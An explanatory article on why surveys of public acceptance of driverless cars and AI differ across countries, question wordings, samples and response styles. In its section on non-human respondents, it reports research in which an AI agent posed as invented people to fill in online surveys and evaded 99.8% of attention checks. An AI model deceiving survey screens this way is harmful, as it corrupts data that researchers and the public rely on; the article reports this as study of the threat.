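# Why polls on public acceptance of autonomous AI vary with country, wording and framing, and how far to rely on them

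## What a poll on autonomous AI measures

Autonomous AI loosely means systems that carry out a task, such as driving a car or running a job on a computer, without a person approving each step. Governments, universities, carmakers and AI companies survey the public about these systems and get conflicting results. Polls about the same driverless taxi can find that people welcome it or fear it, depending on the country, the wording of the question and that week's news. Some of this variation arises because people disagree or change their minds, and the rest comes from how pollsters ask and whom they reach.

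Answers can vary widely between questions in the same interview. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens about AI in general. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, but 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. A journalist could write an accurate story that is either gloomy or cheerful, depending on which topline (the headline percentage that a pollster reports for a question) the story uses.

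### Six meanings of acceptance

Pollsters use "acceptance" for at least six things. Feeling safe as a passenger is a guess about how one would feel during the ride. Trust is a belief that the machine will do its job. Intention to use is a forecast of one's own behaviour, which depends on price and need as well as attitude. Willingness to share the road concerns other people's machines, which a cyclist cannot opt out of. Support for permission is a view about what the law should let others do. Support for restriction is also a view about the law, but a person can support both, because most restrictions (a licence, a test, a human on call) apply to something the law allows.

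Consider three questions a pollster might put:

- Would you feel safe riding in a taxi with no driver?
- Should your city allow taxis with no driver?
- Should the government set stricter safety rules for taxis with no driver?

A man who hates not being at the wheel might refuse to ride in a driverless taxi, but still want them allowed because his blind sister would love to get around on her own, and want them more tightly controlled because he has read about a few crashes. These views don't contradict each other. If everyone in the country shared them, three pollsters asking one question each could report that everybody fears driverless taxis, that everybody wants them on the streets, and that everybody wants them under tighter control. The same goes for AI agents, programs that act on a computer on a user's behalf. Someone can use one every day to book travel, refuse to give it a bank password,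 and support a law requiring a human to approve every payment.

People can be enthusiastic about AI and still think it needs more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 43% of those who expected AI's effect to be "very positive" said that the government had done too little to regulate it, though the figure is rough because the group had only about 90 people. Whether people like a technology is therefore poor evidence of whether they want it regulated, and vice versa.

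### How a respondent arrives at an answer

Psychologists who study surveys mostly think that people form an opinion when asked, rather than report one they already hold. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should allow driverless trucks on highways. The respondent first works out what the question is about, including whether a truck with a safety engineer in the cab counts. She then recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, perhaps about a crash video or a cousin who drives for a living. From these she forms a judgement. Finally, she fits the judgement to the available options, which may be only "favour" and "oppose", and she may adjust it to look consistent or respectable.

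Much of the trouble starts with recall, because nobody can retrieve everything they believe about a subject in the few seconds an interview allows. Tourangeau and Rasinski compared recall to drawing a sample that over-represents the most accessible beliefs. Zaller and Feldman (1992) turned this comparison into a model in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They defined a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and assumed that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. They also assumed that people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment, and that salience depends partly on chance, with recently used thoughts somewhat more likely to come to mind.

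An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change an answer. A woman has ten equally weighty considerations about driverless taxis, six in favour and four against. Three of them come to mind when the pollster calls, and she sides with the majority of the three. If the draw is random, she answers in favour 67% of the time. Then a crash leads the news, so her fear of a crash, one of the four considerations against, is certain to be among the three. Her chance of answering in favour drops to 42%, although she still has the same ten considerations.

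Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked several hundred Americans three questions about government policy and what had gone through their minds. The balance of those remarks correlated at about 0.7 with the answers people had just given. This fits the model but doesn't prove that the thoughts caused the answers. When interviewers asked people to talk through an issue before answering, about three quarters showed some inner conflict over it. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

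That teacher was not unusual. Zaller and Feldman also looked at a 1980 panel whose members answered the same questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Yet the totals hardly moved. On relations with Russia, about 41% favoured cooperation in January and about 43% in June, even though half of the individuals had changed their answer. A steady total doesn't by itself show that people have settled views.

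Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged the four-step account still productive but thought it needed supplements that deal with motivation and with the interview as a social encounter. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes one social motive that David Gal and Derek Rucker identified. People who are frustrated that a survey ignores the issue they care about use another question to express their views on it. A truck driver who fears for his job might well tell a pollster that driverless trucks are unsafe if the poll doesn't ask about jobs.

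### Opinions on things nobody has heard of

All of this gets worse when the subject is unfamiliar, because the respondent has few considerations to draw on. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that on many issues a large part of the public has no real attitude and picks an answer more or less at random, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. He called such answers nonattitudes. His data came from a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, set out the reasoning. Answers two years apart correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.5), and the correlation was typically just as high for answers four years apart. This pattern fits random guessing by part of the sample, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year correlation weaker.

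Critics replied that vague questions could produce the same unstable answers from people with stable attitudes. Smith took a middle position, describing a continuum from no attitude through weak, changeable ones to firm ones. That seems right, and it makes the practical problem harder, since a pollster can't simply sort people into those with opinions and those without.

Some people will give pollsters an opinion on a law that is extremely obscure or doesn't exist. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in that area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which the researchers had made up, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% offered an opinion. When the researchers explicitly offered people a "no opinion" option, the share fell to around one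 in ten. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a further experiment with three invented issues and concluded that much of the effect comes from pressure to answer, created by how interviewers ask the question and how they treat a "don't know".

British respondents have been more cautious, but some still give opinions on invented legislation. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that when the polling firm YouGov asked about the imaginary act in Britain, 18% gave a view, half of them for repeal and half against. Another British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, put the share at 15% for one invented bill and 11% for another. In that study, people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give a view on an invented bill, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to.

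People who answer such questions are mostly guessing what they mean, and earlier questions can influence the guess. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill on bank regulation. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, presumably because those questions made the bill sound like a cure for inflation. In a repeat with a different issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made the subject clear.

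AI in general is more familiar to respondents than the Public Affairs Act. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Most people also have some idea of what it would be like to sit in a car with nobody driving. A question on licensing "agentic systems" or on liability for "high-risk autonomous models" is much more like one on the Monetary Control Bill. Respondents will interpret the words as best they can, and many will answer. How many do so depends heavily on whether the question offers an explicit "don't know" option, which according to Smith typically raises the share of people who choose that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points.

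### Samples, and what the margin of error leaves out

In a probability sample, the pollster knows every person's chance of selection, for example because a computer picked home addresses at random. Many commercial polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The pollster then weights the answers so that the panel resembles the population. If young men make up 5% of the respondents and 10% of the country, each young man's answer counts double. Probability samples need weighting too, because many of the people selected never reply.

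Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. People who join an online panel may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, sex and education, and weighting by those traits won't correct for that. This is a particular concern in polls about AI, where being at ease with technology may affect people's answers.

The margin of error applies to probability samples. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p says yes, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, this is 0.031, or about 3 points either way. About 95 of 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of what the pollster would get by asking everyone the same question in the same way. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Weighting usually widens the margin. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 1,330 respondents, the formula gives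 2.7 points, but the published figure is 3.5. For an opt-in panel, nobody knows the chances of selection, so a margin of error rests on the assumption that the weights have made the panel equivalent to a random sample.

The phrase "the same question in the same way" leaves out most of what can go wrong. The margin of error covers chance differences in who is sampled, but not bias from the thoughts that the questionnaire brings to everybody's mind, which can be far larger than 3 points. The inflation questions more than doubled support for the Monetary Control Bill. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked about American reporters in Russia.

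The margin of error also does not cover people the pollster cannot reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of adults never go online, and that 30% of them would ride in a driverless taxi, compared with 50% of everybody else. The true figure is then 48%, but an online poll will centre on 50% however many people take it. With 100,000 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 0.3 points, although the poll is about 2 points too high.

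### Respondents who are not people

Online polls now have a newer problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in surveys under an invented age, income and party, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to catch bots and careless people. By his calculation, between 10 and 52 such respondents could have reversed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls, averaging 1,599 people, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race. He thought samples based on home addresses or random phone numbers were probably immune. (Lopsided results are also much safer. Overturning a 65% majority in a poll of 1,600 would take about 480 extra respondents on the other side.)

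Whether many such agents are answering surveys is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that he had not shown that an agent could survive inside a panel that tracks its members' devices and histories. One of these critics works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of five detection tests, against 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may be humans who pasted in text. A Prolific-funded preprint, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found lower rates, under 1% across twelve companies and about 16% at a thirteenth,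 Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk also had the worst rate in the other study, so the failure rate seems to depend heavily on where a pollster buys the sample.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. This is only one question, and respondents using AI had an unusually strong personal stake in it, but the result suggests that machine respondents could lead polls to overstate how much the public likes AI.

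### Levels, differences and changes

People who cite polls on autonomous AI make three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

"Most people want driverless taxis off the streets" is a claim about a level, the hardest kind to support because every error in the sample or the question directly affects the number. To support it, a pollster needs a sample that covers the population, a question that respondents understood, and similar results from other reasonable wordings. A majority of 52% on a single wording is close to worthless when wording and order can move answers by 15 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much, has more room for error.

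Some errors cancel when a poll compares groups, as in the claim that older people are warier than younger people. If a slanted question adds 8 points to the yes answers of both groups, the gap between them is still correct. But the gap can mislead if the groups respond differently to the question itself. *Measurement*, a text on ageing and self-reports, warns that a gap between age groups can be a true difference, a difference in how people answer, or an unknown mixture of the two. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because people in some places are more likely to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Small groups also add random error. For the 90 or so enthusiasts in the Annenberg survey, the margin of error is at least 10 points either way.

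Repeated polls can show whether support for driverless cars has fallen since a crash, even if the question is biased, provided the pollster keeps the wording, the order of questions and the kind of sample the same. But the margin of error on the difference between two random samples of 1,000 is about 4.4 points, so a fall from 50% to 47% may be only sampling error. A larger fall might show that people have come to think worse of driverless cars, or only that the crash is the first thing that comes to mind that week. The pollster has to ask again some months later, when the crash is no longer in the news, to tell which.

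## Surveys of self-driving cars across countries

The largest survey of how people feel about self-driving cars is part of the World Risk Poll, which the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation runs with the polling company Gallup. The foundation's report, *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), covers 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Interviewers told them to suppose that within a few years cars could drive themselves, then asked whether they would "feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver, or not". Worldwide, 27% said they would and 65% said they would not. The other 8% didn't know or wouldn't answer.

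In every country, more people said no than yes. Denmark came closest to an even split, with 45% saying yes. The United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan followed at 44%, then Italy (43%), Spain and Kyrgyzstan (41%), Sweden (40%), Saudi Arabia (39%), and Iran and Nepal (38%). The lowest figures were 8.4% in Indonesia, 11.2% in Zambia and 11.3% in Gabon, according to the foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe*.

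The question covers only how safe people would feel as passengers. It also offers no middle answer, so a person who would feel a bit nervous has to pick a side.

The foundation has since run two more waves, surveying 146,910 people in 2023 and 143,459 in 2025, according to its *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* (2026). Each wave repeats only a core of questions and adds different modules, according to *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), so a new wave doesn't necessarily bring a new figure on driverless cars. The 27% is a 2021 figure, and anyone who quotes it should give the date.

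### Surveys from the 2010s

In 2014, Schoettle and Sivak of the University of Michigan gave the same questionnaire to people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and then to people in China, India and Japan. In *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles* (2014), they reported on 3,255 people, between 501 and 610 per country. They asked, "What is your general opinion regarding autonomous and self-driving vehicles?" They also asked how concerned people would be about riding in a completely self-driving vehicle and how they would use the spare time on board. One answer to the last question was that they would not ride in one at all.

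| Country | Positive opinion | "Very concerned" about riding | Would not ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 12% | 3% |
| India | 84% | 40% | 8% |
| Australia | 62% | 28% | 21% |
| United States | 56% | 36% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 26% | 23% |
| Japan | 43% | 20% | 33% |

Of the six countries, India had the second most positive opinion but also the most respondents who were very concerned. Japan had the second fewest very concerned respondents, after China, but the most who would refuse to ride. A country's rank therefore depends on the question, even within one survey. Response style may explain part of this, since half of the Japanese respondents chose "neutral" on the opinion question and Indians often chose answers beginning with "very".

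The Chinese and Indian samples were also unusual. Schoettle and Sivak recruited through the website SurveyMonkey, which had a pool of about 400,000 people in each country. They ran the Indian survey in English, and 93% of its respondents had a university degree and 79% were under 40. Schoettle and Sivak acknowledged that these respondents might not represent the population, but thought they probably represented the first buyers of such cars. The Indian results are therefore useful to carmakers but give governments little evidence of what Indians in general think.

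Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed 58 surveys about self-driving cars available by early 2018. The one with the widest reach was by Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter (2015), who recruited 4,886 people in 109 countries through a crowdsourcing website. According to Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, it found large differences between countries and widespread worry about safety, legal liability and misuse of the software. But the sample averages only 45 people per country. Even with random sampling, the margin of error for a group that size is about 15 percentage points either way, so the survey can't rank most of those countries.

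Tennant and colleagues put more trust in the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, because it uses probability samples and face-to-face interviews. Its interviewers questioned 27,801 people across the European Union about driverless cars in late 2014, and the Commission published another survey, of 27,901 people, in 2017. In the 2014 survey, 21% of people outside the UK were comfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car and 61% were uncomfortable. The UK figures were almost the same, at 21% and 59%.

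In July 2016, Tennant and colleagues surveyed 11,827 drivers online in eleven European countries, with funding from the tyre company Goodyear. They asked about driving alongside driverless cars as well as using them, since most people will encounter one on the road before they ride in one. On a seven-point scale, 44% were uncomfortable with using a driverless car and 26% were comfortable. For driving alongside one, 41% were uncomfortable and 29% comfortable. The two answers correlated at 0.82, so the drivers in this survey who disliked one idea mostly disliked the other.

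Their results also show how easily such percentages change. Outside the UK, 57% of respondents to a similar survey in 2015 were uncomfortable with riding, compared with 43% in 2016. This is weak evidence that attitudes improved, because the 2015 survey used a four-point scale with no middle option, and a fifth of respondents chose the middle in 2016. The list of countries had also shrunk from fourteen to ten. The share who were comfortable hardly moved, from 30% to 27%. At the end of the 2016 questionnaire, Tennant and colleagues repeated the question about using a driverless car. Excluding the don't-knows, 39% gave a different answer than they had a few pages earlier, and twice as many had become more comfortable as less.

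A later survey by Tennant in the US, the UK and ten EU countries had a similar balance of opinion. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), around half of respondents were uncomfortable with riding in or driving alongside self-driving cars, and around 30% were comfortable.

### Newer rankings

Voronoi's chart *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?*, which circulates online, ranks India, Pakistan, Brazil and China highest among 21 countries. The data come from *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for which the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and a partner lab surveyed more than 1,000 people in each country in October and November 2023. Respondents said whether they trusted self-driving cars "a great deal", "a lot", "a little" or "not at all".

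The chart ranks countries by "a great deal" alone, which only 6% of respondents chose. Adding those who said "a lot" puts China first with 55%, followed by India with 51% and Pakistan with 36%. (The text beside the chart gives China 60%, which doesn't match its own table.) Brazil drops from third to a tie for eighth. Japan is nearly last on both measures, but only 21% of Japanese respondents trusted the cars "not at all", compared with 51% of Americans and 52% of Britons. Most Japanese respondents, 65%, chose "a little". Whether Japan is among the most distrustful countries or one of the milder ones therefore depends on which answers the analyst groups together.

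In the newest large survey, conducted from 21 November to 5 December 2025, Ipsos (2026) asked 23,722 adults in 31 countries whether they agreed that they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car. On average, 36% agreed and 36% disagreed, and most of the rest chose the middle option. VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* reports that agreement was highest in Thailand (66%), India (62%) and Malaysia (61%), and lowest in Belgium (20%), Hungary (20%) and France (18%).

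This 36% isn't comparable with the World Risk Poll's 27%, so the difference doesn't show that people are warming to the cars. The World Risk Poll's global figure is weighted by population, so China and India count heavily, while Ipsos counts Singapore as much as China. The surveys also cover different countries and offer different answers. VanNieuwkuyk, who works for Ipsos, writes that trust in autonomous driving is "quietly growing", but in the same article calls the survey the first edition of a series, so there are no earlier results to compare it with.

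The order of the countries changes even more than the averages. The table below uses the Ipsos net score, the percentage who would feel safe minus the percentage who would not. Countries outside the World Risk Poll's top ten can have scored at most 38% in that poll, the figure for Nepal, which came tenth.

| Country | Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2021: would feel safe | Voronoi, 2023 data: trust "a lot" or "a great deal" | Ipsos, 2025: net score |
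|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 43% | 18% | −10 |
| Spain | 41% | 22% | −5 |
| Sweden | 40% | not surveyed | −32 |
| China | 38% or less | 55% | +39 |
| India | 38% or less | 51% | +47 |
| Japan | 38% or less | 14% | −4 |
| United States | 38% or less | 19% | −25 |

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, Italy, Spain and Sweden were all ahead of China and India. In the two later surveys, whichever of the three took part were far behind both countries. Sweden, for example, came seventh out of 121 in the World Risk Poll but 26th out of 31 in the Ipsos survey. Indonesia rose from the bottom of the World Risk Poll to a net score of +38 in a later survey. Denmark, which led in 2021, took part in neither later survey.

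These surveys can't establish whether Swedes turned against self-driving cars in four years, because the question also changed. The best-known series of repeated polls, by the American Automobile Association, covers only the United States.

Some of the country ranking is more stable across surveys. China and India ranked well above the United States and the UK in 2014, 2023 and 2025. The World Economic Forum's *These are the countries that trust self-driving cars the most* (2020) describes a six-country comparison by the consultancy Deloitte in which China also ranked first.

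### Who the pollsters reached

Surveys that rank China and India highest may agree partly because they missed the same kinds of people. Ipsos describes its samples in 17 countries as representative of adults under 75. It says that its respondents in 13 others, including China, Thailand and Indonesia, are more urban, more educated or richer than the general population, and that its Indian sample is urban.

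The twelve countries with the highest net scores all have the more urban or affluent kind of sample. Among the 17 representative samples, only South Korea's has a positive score, at just +9. A headline that people in emerging economies trust self-driving cars could just as well describe only those who live in cities and have good internet connections.

Sampling may not have produced the gap, because the countries with unrepresentative samples are also mostly in Asia and Latin America, and anything else those places have in common could produce the same pattern. Ireland, whose sample is also more urban or affluent than its population, scored −21. A fair test would compare educated city-dwellers in India with those in France.

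The World Risk Poll included people without internet access, so its results give some idea of how much leaving them out would change a country's figure. Among people with secondary education, 30% of those with internet access would feel safe in a driverless car, compared with 20% of those without. With that difference, a poll that missed the offline half of a country would overstate the share who would feel safe by about 5 points. That could change the order of countries with similar figures, but it is small compared with the 48-point gap between Thailand and France.

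### Explanations for the gaps

In the World Risk Poll, people with more education were more likely to say they would feel safe in a self-driving car. The shares were 35% of those with post-secondary education, 28% with secondary and 25% with primary or less. Differences in internet access seem to explain much of this gap, since the figures among people with access are 35%, 30% and 31%.

Education and internet access cannot account for the spread between countries. When respondents worldwide are divided into six groups by these two traits, the share who would feel safe in a self-driving car ranges from 20% to 35%. If those shares held in every country, each country's total would fall within that range, whatever its mix of people. The total is 45% in Denmark and 8.4% in Indonesia, so something else about the countries, or about how people there answer surveys, must affect the results.

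Gender is even less likely to explain differences between countries, because men and women each make up about half of the population almost everywhere. It can matter a great deal within a country, though. In Afghanistan, 54% of men and 34% of women would feel safe in a self-driving car. Lloyd's Register Foundation thinks this probably reflects norms that deter many Afghan women from driving alone. But women who aren't allowed to drive might especially welcome a car that needs no driver, and the poll didn't ask people for their reasons. Elsewhere the gap is usually small. In the European survey by Tennant and colleagues, men were slightly more positive than women in every country except Italy.

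VanNieuwkuyk suggests that developing markets are enthusiastic partly because people who live with dangerous roads welcome a machine that might drive better. The evidence from individuals does not support this explanation. According to the foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars*, 24% of people who were very worried about road crashes would feel safe in a driverless car, compared with 30% of those who weren't worried. The difference is modest, and anxious people may simply worry about both crashes and driverless cars.

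Within countries, attitudes to technology and driving help predict people's opinions of driverless cars. Tennant and colleagues analysed eleven countries separately. In all eleven, people who were optimistic about technology had a better opinion of driverless cars, and people who enjoyed driving had a worse one, so these patterns don't merely reflect differences between countries. Saravanos analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about a car that drives itself under set conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Age and gender did little to predict whether drivers intended to use such a car. Those who intended to use one were mainly those who expected it to be useful and enjoyable and thought that people important to them would approve.

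That last result is less informative than it sounds, because expecting to find a car useful and fun is close to wanting one. The survey firms had also removed people who rarely drive and those who answered "I don't know" to every question about what the technology can do. These people probably have the least settled views. Saravanos pooled all 17 countries into a single model, which wasn't designed to explain why they differ.

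Optimism about AI in general doesn't explain the World Risk Poll's ranking either. Of the ten countries with the most favourable balance of views on AI in that poll, only Denmark and Sweden were also among the ten where most people would feel safe in a driverless car. South Korea and Japan had the most favourable balance of views on AI but weren't among those ten.

Trust in institutions is a popular explanation for the differences between countries, but the evidence for it compares places rather than individuals. Ipsos found that 51% of people in Latin America and 50% in Asia-Pacific trusted carmakers to protect their data, compared with 34% in Europe and 31% in North America. The regional pattern was much the same for self-driving cars. 45% of people in Asia-Pacific and 41% in Latin America would feel safe in one, while Europeans and North Americans leaned towards feeling unsafe. This correlation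 across four regions doesn't show that the people who trust carmakers are the ones who would ride in a self-driving car, and trusting a company with data is different from trusting the safety of its cars. A habit of agreeing with statements would also raise both figures. Nor does trust easily explain why Denmark and Afghanistan were one point apart in the World Risk Poll, since it is hard to think of a kind of institutional trust they share.

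The evidence that exposure to driverless cars explains these differences is no stronger. Among the countries where companies are testing or operating them, Ipsos found positive scores in China, South Korea and Singapore, negative ones in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Belgium, and a near-even split in Japan. Voronoi suggests that rapid innovation encourages people in emerging markets and that publicised accidents discourage people in rich ones, but cites no test of either idea. Living in a country that has driverless cars is also a poor measure of exposure, since a robotaxi service in Phoenix does nothing to familiarise someone in rural Maine with them.

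## Surveys of AI across countries, and how far their gaps are real

Surveys about AI in general also find wide gaps between countries. Three of them are large enough to compare dozens of countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI by Stanford University's institute HAI, draws on all three.

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a yearly online survey. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, with about 1,000 in each of 15 countries and about 500 in each of the rest. On average, 51% agreed that products and services using AI made them excited, and 50% agreed that such products made them nervous. The share who agreed they were excited was 79% in India, 76% in Indonesia and 29% in Britain.

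The survey with the most countries comes from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report on 48,340 people in 47 countries who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. By trust they mean being willing to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. In emerging economies 57% trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. For accepting its use, the figures were 84% and 65%. (Acceptance here can be lukewarm. Overall 72% accepted AI, but most people described their acceptance as low or moderate.)

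*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in 10, and used panels recruited by probability sampling in the United States and Australia. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". The median shares across countries were 16% mainly excited, 34% mainly concerned and 42% equally both. The share mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, and the share mainly excited ranged from 9% in Canada to 29% in Israel.

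Gillespie and colleagues call the gap between emerging and advanced economies one of their most striking findings, but it is almost absent from the Pew data. The table sorts Pew's countries by Gillespie and colleagues' classification and counts Indonesia and Kenya, which were not in their survey, as emerging.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues: trust AI | 57% | 39% |
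| Gillespie and colleagues: accept AI | 84% | 65% |
| Poushter and colleagues: mainly excited (median country) | 16% | 15.5% |
| Poushter and colleagues: mainly concerned (median country) | 32% | 37% |

Leaving out people who gave no answer changes Pew's figures only slightly, to 18% and 16% mainly excited and 34% and 38% mainly concerned. Trust and excitement are different, so both surveys could be right. But the surveys also differ in whom they reached and how they let people answer, and either difference could produce a gap of this size.

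### Whom the online surveys miss

Ipsos reached unusually urban, educated or affluent people in 15 of the 32 countries, including India, China and Indonesia, as it did in many countries in its survey on self-driving cars. In its report on India, Ipsos (2026) describes the respondents as "affluent Indian online consumers".

Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but not on education, and half of respondents had been to university. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian sample was much more urban and educated than the country's population. Gillespie and colleagues reply that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remain after they control for age and education. That helps, but these controls have the same limits as weighting, because Nigerians who didn't finish school but belong to an online panel are probably unlike most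 others with the same education.

The Pew survey gives an idea of how many people are missing. In India, only 46% of adults said they had heard even a little about AI. If 79% of this group were excited, as in the Ipsos sample, and nobody was excited about something they had never heard of, then 36% of all Indian adults would be excited. The same calculation for Japan, where 89% had heard of AI and 47% of the Ipsos sample were excited, gives 42%. Under these assumptions, India would go from 32 points ahead of Japan to about 6 points behind.

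This calculation is rough because awareness has probably grown since early 2025 and 19% of Indians surveyed didn't answer the question about it. Even if all of them had heard of AI, India's figure would be 51%, far below 79%.

Indonesia shows the same problem. In the Ipsos sample, 89% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Pew interviewed Indonesians at home and found that 43% had heard nothing at all about it.

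The two kinds of survey even give opposite results on whether people in rich or poor countries know more about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people in emerging economies said they knew about AI, compared with 46% in advanced ones. Poushter and colleagues found that the share who had heard a lot about AI rose steeply with national income, with a correlation of 0.81 across countries. The results on AI use conflict too. More than 80% of employees in the Melbourne/KPMG samples from India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, but Stanford HAI cites data on whole populations in which adoption rises with income per head. These findings are compatible if the online middle class in poorer countries uses AI heavily and much of the rest of the population doesn't use it at all.

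Surveys that reach the rest of the population have a different weakness, because some respondents may never have heard of AI. Poushter and colleagues report that 74% of Indians said how AI made them feel, although only 46% said they had heard of it. So at least 28% described their feelings about AI without having said they had heard of it, and in Indonesia the figure is at least 41%. Interviewers had given respondents a one-sentence description of AI, but many of these answers are probably still close to the nonattitudes that Converse described. Many such people may well have chosen "equally concerned and excited", which sounds like a safe answer.

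### Saying yes to both questions

People also differ in how they use answer scales, whatever the question is about. Researchers call these habits response styles. Acquiescent responders tend to agree with statements, extreme responders prefer the ends of a scale ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"), and midpoint responders keep to the middle.

In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2022) summarises three of her studies of how people's habits in answering survey questions distort comparisons between countries. In a mail survey of 26 countries, respondents in Japan had the weakest tendency to agree regardless of the question (acquiescence) and the strongest tendency to disagree, and they chose the middle of the scale most often. Respondents in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than those in northern and western Europe.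 Respondents in China showed medium acquiescence, often chose the middle of the scale and rarely chose either end, while those in India showed the reverse on nearly all of these measures.

The gap between India and Japan in the Ipsos figures looks very much like a difference in response style. In India, 79% agreed that AI products made them excited and 63% that they made them nervous. In Japan, the figures were 47% and 31%. India is 32 points higher on both questions, so excitement exceeds nervousness by 16 points in each country.

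If Indians and Japanese felt the same about AI, but Indians were 32 points more likely to agree with any statement about it, the survey would produce these same results. A newspaper could report from the first statement that Indians are far more enthusiastic than the Japanese, and from the second that they are far more afraid. Subtracting each country's agreement with one statement from its agreement with the other removes the effect of this tendency to agree, if the tendency adds the same number of points to both. That can only be roughly true, since no percentage can go above 100.

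Real ambivalence would produce the same numbers. A programmer in Bangalore who loves her coding assistant but worries that it will take her job could truthfully agree with both statements. The two Indian percentages add up to 142, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both. The Japanese percentages add up to 78, so at least 22% agreed with neither, and possibly nobody agreed with both. The totals don't show whether the Indians who agreed with both are torn or simply agreeable, or whether the Japanese who agreed with neither are indifferent or reluctant to agree.

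A pollster could distinguish people with mixed feelings from those who agree with everything by adding a statement such as "AI products leave me calm". Someone who is torn would agree that AI makes her nervous and disagree that it leaves her calm, but someone who agrees with everything would agree with both. Harzing found that asking people to rank answers by preference removed the differences in response style, while moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale did very little to reduce acquiescence.

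Pew's question works somewhat like a ranking, because it asks people to weigh excitement against concern, not to agree with a statement. India's lead in excitement disappears on that question.

| | Excited (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | Difference | Mainly excited (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | Mainly concerned (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | 16% | 19% |
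| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 | 16% | 28% |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | −33 | 13% | 39% |

Pew found that 39% of Indians and 55% of Japanese were equally concerned and excited about AI. Among those who gave an answer, the shares were 53% and 56%. If Indians were much more torn than the Japanese, their share should have been higher, so these results suggest that response style explains the Ipsos gap better than ambivalence does. The evidence isn't decisive, because Pew's Indian sample included villagers whom Ipsos missed, and people who feel very little either way may also choose "equally".

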